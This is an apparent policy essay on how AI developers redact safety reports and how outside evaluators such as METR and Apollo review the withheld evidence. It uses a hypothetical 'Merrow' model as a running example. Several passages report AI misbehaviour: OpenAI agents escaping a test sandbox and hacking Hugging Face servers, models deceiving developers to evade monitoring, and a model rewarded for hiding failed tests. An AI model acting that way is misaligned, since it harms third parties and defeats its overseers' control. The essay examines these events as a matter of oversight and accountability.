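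The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show this by other means. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties apply from August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

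Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) write a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the test results and safeguards, only if and so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer can skip even this summary if it judges its model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that was on the market before the code appeared or has already passed the full assessment. However, the code covers more kinds of danger than SB 53, since it also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

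| Rules | What a developer may remove | What it must say in return | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Content whose removal is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law | The character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
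| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | The same | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Content that would undermine its safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Nothing specific | The AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions |

In the United States, readers should learn that something is missing, but no official is required to have read the missing material. In Europe, a regulator has the report, but the public may not be able to tell where the summary leaves material out.

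### The dispute over trade secrets

Trade secrecy has attracted more criticism than any other ground for redaction. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined four state bills, including early versions of the California and New York laws. Information generally qualifies as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and its secrecy has commercial value. This can include knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. Testing procedures are a typical example, and readers need them to judge a safety result.

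Hattingh distinguishes honest redactions from opportunistic ones. A company might invent a very efficient test that any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and the public would see the result but not the method. Another company might have only a weak claim to secrecy and redact mainly to avoid criticism. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, so until then the company decides for itself.

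Neither of the enacted state laws does much about this. New York's earlier bill would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted text, but the final version does not. Illinois comes closer with a law that takes effect in 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), adds independent audits of safety compliance. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to rule on trade secrets, a task that requires evidence and legal argument.

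He proposed barring developers from citing trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. He also proposed requiring them to submit their redactions to the Attorney General, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the company's side and any alternative wording it offered. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work somewhat like this, and they let members of the public petition for a challenge.

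There is a good case for some exemption. A test method can reveal how a company gets the best performance out of its models, and rivals would get for nothing what the company paid to discover. If developers had to publish every good test, they would have less reason to invent one. The US Constitution also limits a state's power to require disclosure. Trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data would be a taking if the company had submitted it under a promise of confidentiality, but not if it had submitted it after the law stopped promising confidentiality.

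Hattingh uses the same case to argue for acting early. Whether a developer can object to disclosure depends largely on what it could reasonably expect when it invested, and a law with an unqualified exemption leads it to expect secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, partly because tobacco companies had always been allowed to keep them secret. SB 53 passed with the exemption unqualified, and the longer developers rely on it, the harder it will probably be to narrow.

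These arguments for secrecy apply mainly to publication. If an official reads the unredacted text in confidence, competitors learn nothing and the secret keeps its value. A state office would need staff who understand the tests, and a single archive of every laboratory's secrets would attract thieves. But confidential review would address most of the criticism without changing the exemption.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

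SB 53 lets a developer protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets", and New York's wording is equivalent. Read literally, neither clause covers another company's secrets. This matters for tests built on unpublished laboratory data, as several of OpenAI's biology tests are. It is unclear whether a developer could redact such data if a laboratory owned them and had licensed them to the developer in confidence.

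To withhold a supplier's secrets, a developer would most likely rely on the ground for complying with federal or state law. Federal and state statutes prohibit disclosing someone else's trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it, so the developer could argue that publication would break them. The position is less clear for information that is confidential only under a contract. State courts enforce non-disclosure agreements, but an agreement isn't itself a federal or state law, and a company can't normally avoid a statutory duty by signing a contract with somebody else. Neither state's act resolves this. The EU code protects "sensitive commercial information" without specifying whose, which gives developers more room to withhold a supplier's secrets.

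A developer can usually avoid the question by leaving the supplier's material out of its summary. It would do better to settle the question when it signs the agreement, by reserving the right to publish the result, name the supplier and state that the score depends on confidential data. The same applies to contracts with outside evaluators, which often determine what an evaluator may later tell the public.

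Governments also impose secrecy, and SB 53 yields to it almost completely. The act allows redactions on grounds of national security and federal law, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency tested a model for its ability to help with nuclear weapons under a contract that forbade the developer to mention the findings, California's duty to summarise them would lapse. If the contract also forbade the developer to acknowledge the test, the duty to describe the redaction would lapse too. New York's act has no matching clause, although federal law would override it in a direct conflict.

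The federal government's own testing scheme is even less transparent. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, described the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government tests for, what would count as a bad result, or how a given model did.

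A Freedom of Information Act request may not help much. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an agency can withhold a company's commercial information at least where the company keeps it private and the government has assured it of confidentiality. Test results that a developer supplies on those terms would closely fit this description. The developer can still disclose whatever its agreement allows, such as which agency tested the model, in which month, and whether its own conclusion relies on the findings.

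### Silence and half-truths

Securities law distinguishes silence from misleading statements. Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against deceiving investors, forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make what the company did say misleading. For decades courts disagreed about whether a company could break the rule by saying nothing about a subject it had a duty to disclose.

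The Supreme Court settled this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur heavy fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that federal rules had required the company to disclose the threat, so its silence was fraud.

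The court unanimously rejected that theory. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions, even if some other rule required disclosure. In a pure omission, the company says nothing about a subject, and its silence does not change the meaning of anything else it said. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

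Silence can still be unlawful, because regulators can enforce disclosure rules directly and a company that registers new shares for public sale can be liable to buyers if its registration statement omits a fact required by law. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court also left lower courts to decide which statements count as half-truths.

Merrow's trial shows how the line would fall. Suppose Merrow is selling shares and its system card contains this sentence, next to a redacted table:

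> Our trial found that Merrow 4 gave novices only modest help, well below our threshold for concern.

The ratio was 1.6 and the threshold was 2.0, so Merrow could defend each word of its sentence. But the confidence interval ran up to 2.1, above the threshold, and the hidden table shows that the model helped far more with some steps than with others. An investor worried about lawsuits or a forced withdrawal would read the sentence very differently after seeing either fact, which makes it a strong candidate for a half-truth. A note that Merrow had removed a table "for public safety" would probably not change that, because a reader would assume that the table held dangerous details consistent with the reassuring sentence.

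If Merrow had never mentioned the trial, Rule 10b-5(b) would probably not apply, unless the omission made some other statement about the model's safety misleading. The rule also would not apply to a summary that gave the interval and warned that the withheld table indicates higher risk. Merrow could then keep the table secret, because the rule requires only enough qualification to stop the published words from misleading readers. A card that prints "ratio 1.6, threshold 2.0" with no adjectives is a harder case. The numbers are correct but the comparison is still reassuring, so a court would have to consider what the rest of the card led readers to believe.

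The same reasoning applies to government tests. "A federal agency tested this model before release" will suggest to most people that the model passed. If the agency found a serious problem and the developer is not allowed to mention it, the developer should leave the sentence out or add that it cannot disclose the findings.

The securities rule gives the public only limited protection. It covers shares in both private and listed companies, but only people who bought or sold securities can sue under it, and they must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. Fear of a pandemic is therefore not grounds for a claim. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer's report doesn't comply if it leaves out the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments altogether. The law's ban on "misleading" statements doesn't mention omissions,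 but a court would probably treat a half-truth as misleading under SB 53 too.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case arose from an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

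The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. The first includes the allegation that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. Because this allegation concerns statements OpenAI made, the state doesn't have to argue that silence alone was deceptive.

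News accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53 and no claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident on time. The first claim could in principle include a breach of SB 53, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law can cover breaches of other statutes, but the news accounts don't describe one.

SB 53's wording may explain why. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and no such harm has come to light in the Hugging Face attack. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. OpenAI could contest several parts of that definition. The older law is also easier to use, because the state generally has to show only that the public was likely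 to be deceived, and SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't apply.

The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while in this suit the state seeks a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, so the total could be much higher given how many people use ChatGPT.

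A separate complaint concerns what OpenAI told the state. It blames the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" for the fact that nobody knows the full extent of the problem, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena and says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If that is accurate, the state had not yet obtained the unredacted record through its power to demand documents, which is a bad sign for a system that relies on developers to keep one for five years.

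OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company has published a technical report on the attack and commissioned an independent one. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

In September, before the suit, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise is welcome, but it also makes it legally riskier for OpenAI to stay silent about a later incident, because people who have been told that a company will disclose even doubtful incidents have reason to think that an empty log means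 nothing happened.

The suit may eventually reveal more than any of the disclosure laws has. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautioned that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

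## Statements from outside evaluators who have seen the withheld evidence

If a developer agrees, an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation independent of the developer, can read the evidence left out of a report. The developer removes whatever it wants to keep secret before publishing its documents, and shows the removed material to the evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator then tells the public, who still cannot see the evidence, whether the removals matter. This can happen much sooner than discovery in a lawsuit, which is slow and takes place only after something has gone wrong.

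STREAM calls for a statement from a third party when a developer omits hazardous details, and Merrow promised one from the Tarn Institute in its second notice. The value of such a statement depends on what the evaluator could read and what it was free to say afterwards. Both have varied widely, even among METR's projects at Anthropic.

### METR's review of October 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR the draft of its pilot report on sabotage, with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. It asked METR to publicly judge the redactions on four criteria: scope, justification, balance and materiality (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

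Scope means the nature and extent of the redactions, which METR found relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. This confirmation is useful because readers otherwise cannot know that an unmarked page is complete.

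METR had to say whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing text. It agreed that all the removed text was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive, and thought that publishing it would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. It weighed these concerns against society's interest in transparency and judged that, in each case, publishing the text would have had little or no benefit for transparency or safety.

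METR asked for more on materiality. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be a serious sabotage risk, and that the same conclusion held for its successor, Opus 4.1. Both claims are easier to believe if neither model was a dramatic leap over the one before it, and Anthropic had redacted its evidence on that point. METR recommended a summary. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. (Effective compute is the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware.)

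The added wording described the type of evidence METR had seen but gave no figure or range. METR considered this appropriate and said that these were the only redactions whose content was material to its assessment. It also disclosed that it had been unable to directly verify the compute estimates, on which its agreement partly rested.

Anthropic framed the materiality criterion too narrowly. It asked only whether the redactions mattered to METR's disagreements with the report, but a hidden passage can be just as important to a point the evaluator accepts. METR sensibly answered the broader question anyway.

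All four criteria, like SB 53's redaction rule, concern text that a developer cuts from a draft, so they miss evidence that was never in the draft. METR ran into this problem when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but METR noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR stated that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

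### The acceleration assessment of November 2026

When nothing important is missing, the evaluator's statement can be very short. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence. METR said that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted explicitly in the text. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

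METR could not make that statement about its next large project. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR then gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version.

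METR was free to publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it warns in the first paragraph that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next twelve months.

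The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Public evidence supports the estimate of the overall rate, because METR could publish an analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index. Since October 2025, those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers can also see how much the figure depends on the choice of analysis, because Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

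Readers have much less evidence about what caused the acceleration or what might stop it. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The items it saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much like a Vaughn index, the table lets readers match a gap to the conclusion it weakens. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

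Some of the unredacted evidence was weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and that an individual's productivity differs from the speed at which a company improves its models.

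Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR conceded it had not achieved transparency about the evidence and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. That judgement was difficult to form because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, METR's team was not unanimous about the twofold figure.

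### Anthropic's defence and the critics' answer

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he believed Anthropic had made the right choice, but that the company was still weighing it.

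The roadmap argument is serious because, if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing techniques that speed it up would add to that danger. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and had strong reasons to keep its rivals slow. It justifies withholding the methods better than it justifies withholding the size of the gain. A competitor would learn a lot from a description of how Anthropic made its training more efficient, but less from a rounded range for the gain. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold even the range, since rivals would learn from a large number where to look, but outsiders can't judge whether it does.

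In October 2025, METR said that Anthropic's reasons justified the redactions. Brinsa observes that a year later, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

Critics disagreed about how much the redactions mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report at all. He read METR as implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let officials see the full report without revealing it to competitors.

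Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra had raised a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could simply verify. Other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what a good test would be. A subpoena or a more trusted evaluator would help officials find out what is happening at Anthropic, but researchers elsewhere would still have no data with which to improve METR's methods.

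### What METR found in the private August report

On the same day, METR published a separate review of the automated research section in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR had read both the public version of that report and a private one.

The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that research was moving 1.97 times as fast by one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" described that number more informatively than "less than two". ETV Bharat quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

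Anthropic's sentence may well have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers saw an unqualified "not yet", while the company privately thought the answer was close and could go either way. The sentence had the effect of a half-truth, whether or not a court would call it one.

Despite the understatement, METR agreed with the report's main conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026): catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

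This is the best evidence so far that an outside reader can find something the public would otherwise have missed. An index of redactions would probably not have revealed the problem, because it was in a sentence Anthropic had kept. An evaluator had to compare both versions and check whether the public one left the same impression.

The finding also came late. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the "not yet" claim to investors on 14 August, twelve weeks before METR's review. In 2025, by contrast, METR commented on drafts, and Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publishing. METR's list of issues shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor ones to 3 and 9, even though some of the final issues were new. A developer that wants to benefit from outside review should get it while the text can still be changed.

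### Who controls what the evaluator may publish

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a later Reuters story, explains that the companies and reviewers found it hard to agree because the information a company considers its most valuable property may also be relevant to the risk.

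Evaluators have worked under much stricter terms than those now offered. In August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it, a condition that METR disclosed. The terms of a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026 barred the evaluators from disclosing redactions.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. Six METR employees have the highest, with company laptops, desks and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

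| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can block or remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication | No right announced |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Redactions only; no approval needed | Can challenge redactions publicly |
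| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Only information in narrow, predefined categories | Can describe the redactions and say whether they were justified, without revealing the content |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews, with some items refused | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
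| OpenAI and Apollo, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them; that OpenAI declined an attestation |

The acceleration assessment began before the third tier existed, and McCandlish described the two as separate. The newer terms are clearly better for readers, because the older wording, "any non-public information", covers almost everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. How much better will depend on the predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the categories include both, Anthropic could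 probably make many of the same cuts, although METR could now say it disagreed with them.

According to Infobae, Anthropic says an outside evaluator should have expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. The first tier does not meet the last of these conditions, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it can publish. Readers should therefore give less weight to the absence of criticism in SecureBio's review than they would in METR's. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights once the review is done.

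Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. Anthropic's announced terms have no such provision. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding failed tests. Apollo could look for evidence in the training records. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI to attest to whether this had happened. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain which of its conclusions were weakened as a result.

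The rule protects OpenAI from having a careless remark published as fact. It also turns private talk into a statement the company is accountable for. A false attestation about catastrophic risk would probably fall under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, whereas an employee's mistake in casual conversation would not. But OpenAI can tell from a request for an attestation that somebody has been talking, and in a small team it may not be hard to guess who. How readers should interpret a refusal depends on how often OpenAI has granted such requests, so Apollo should publish both the number of requests it made and the number OpenAI declined.

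OpenAI can also request delays to publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access for evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI bases access on what each assessment needs. That may be enough for Apollo's four questions, which concern whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, but it is less suited to finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

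METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* offers to study three subjects with developers: whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating research. CNA reports that METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Under METR's transparency policy, the evaluator may always disclose whether the developer redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

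That last right ought to be the minimum everywhere, because a statement without it cannot serve its purpose. Granting it does not require the developer to reveal anything it could fairly call a secret. Private interviews are harder to reconcile with terms like Apollo's. They are valuable mainly because employees may reveal what the company would not, and the company may refuse an attestation for exactly that kind of information.

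### Four opinions from financial auditing

Outside evaluators write their conclusions in whatever form they like, which makes it easy to soften a bad one. Financial auditors, by contrast, examine a company's accounts and the records behind them, and then give one of four standard opinions on whether the accounts are fair.

Most companies get an unmodified opinion, in which the auditor states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. If the auditor finds a material error confined to one part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for the problem described. If the error affects much of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them, it is pervasive, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which means that the accounts as a whole are not fair.

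Auditors treat missing evidence similarly. They qualify their opinion if the missing evidence could conceal a material error in one part of the accounts. If it could conceal a pervasive error, they issue a disclaimer, stating that they give no opinion.

Under international auditing standards, when a company restricts its auditor's access, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor informs the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, the auditor's next step depends on how far the possible error could extend. If it is confined, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If it could be pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise issue a disclaimer. An auditor who can see in advance that a restriction would lead to a disclaimer should normally turn down the job.

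The Tarn Institute could use the same opinions for section 4 of Merrow's report. That section describes the virus trial but omits the task sheet, the marking scheme and the table of steps. It sets the mark for a workable plan at 80.

| Opinion | Situation | What the Tarn Institute could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | It read all three items and agrees with Merrow | "We read in full everything Merrow removed from section 4, and none of it would change the conclusion we draw from the published text." |
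| Qualified, for an error | It thinks Merrow set the mark for a workable plan too high | "Section 4 is a fair account of the trial, except that we think a plan scoring 65 could work, not 80." |
| Qualified, for missing evidence | Merrow withheld the table | "Section 4 is a fair account of the average results, but Merrow did not show us the table of steps, so we cannot say whether the model is unusually dangerous at any of them." |
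| Adverse | The marking scheme gives most of its points for presentation | "Section 4 is misleading, because the scores do not measure whether a plan would work." |
| Disclaimer | Merrow withheld the marking scheme | "Merrow did not show us the marking scheme, on which every score depends, so we give no opinion on section 4." |

Without a standard form, the institute might have replaced the disclaimer with "We reviewed Merrow's trial but did not have access to the marking scheme." That sentence discloses the same restriction, but most readers would take it as mild approval.

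METR's review of the August risk report comes close to a qualified opinion, since METR accepted that the risk was low but objected to how the section described the acceleration. The acceleration assessment is harder to classify. METR had read the evidence, so a disclaimer would have been wrong, and it was producing its own estimate instead of checking one of Anthropic's. But its readers lacked the evidence. Auditors have no standard opinion for this situation because a listed company publishes its accounts. If those accounts omit a required disclosure, the auditor must even supply it when that is practical and lawful. An AI evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can't do this, so it needs to add a sentence about publication to its opinion, such as "We have read the evidence for this conclusion, but readers cannot check it from what Merrow has published."

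Some restrictions at Anthropic did limit METR's access. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. thezvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic also held back relevant information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive. METR disclosed both restrictions, as an auditor would. An auditor would also have a duty to take the matter to the board, but METR had no equivalent duty.

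### How far readers can rely on the evaluator

Developers choose their outside evaluators, just as companies choose their financial auditors, and good experimental evidence shows that this can corrupt the result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

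AI evaluation has both advantages and disadvantages compared with this. METR takes no payment from developers, although it accepts free use of their models, and METR's *Updates* recorded in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's income as a factory could threaten an auditor's. But nobody rechecks METR's readings, while regulators in many countries inspect a sample of financial auditors' files. Assigning evaluators at random would not achieve much yet, because so few organisations can do the work that METR appears on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's.

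The more realistic pressure on METR comes from its need for access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It is mildly encouraging that OpenAI signed an agreement with METR eleven days after METR publicly said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and redacted most of the best evidence. But the negotiations had presumably started well before then, so the agreement doesn't show that evaluators can criticise developers without risking access. A stronger safeguard would be a fixed term of access that the developer cannot cut short because of what the evaluator publishes.

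Even an evaluator under no pressure has to decide what is material, and reasonable people who read the same pages may disagree, as METR's staff did. When an evaluator says that a redaction "does not affect our conclusions", those conclusions depend on its own assumptions about what would be dangerous. A reader worried about a different danger could find the same passage decisive. In 2025, for example, METR could reasonably treat a detail of Anthropic's data filtering as immaterial to sabotage, but the same detail might matter a lot to someone studying biological risk.

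Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing two conclusions, one based only on the public evidence and one based on everything they have read. The difference shows readers how much the withheld evidence changed the evaluator's conclusion, without revealing any of that evidence. METR came close to this with the benchmark estimate of 1.9 and its overall judgement of about 2, which suggests that the redacted evidence did little to change the central figure. It gave no such pair for the 80% it attributed to AI, where readers have more need of it. The Tarn Institute could do the same for Merrow by stating how likely it thought a workable plan was before and after it read the marking scheme. If two members of its team disagreed, it could publish both answers.

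## Reporting results that outsiders cannot check

An outside evaluator can read everything a developer has withheld from the public and still not know whether a result is right, as METR found with Anthropic's compute estimates in 2025. Most readers have even less evidence, because most figures come from a single source. In the data behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

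### A label for an unverified result

Developers should attach a short label to any result that has not been independently checked. The label should state who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, what nobody has checked, which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and what finding would overturn it.

It matters which version of a model was tested, because developers often test more than one. For an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual restrictions (METR, 2026). A score from the final version reflects what customers get, while a score from the railfree version is closer to what someone could get after breaking the safeguards.

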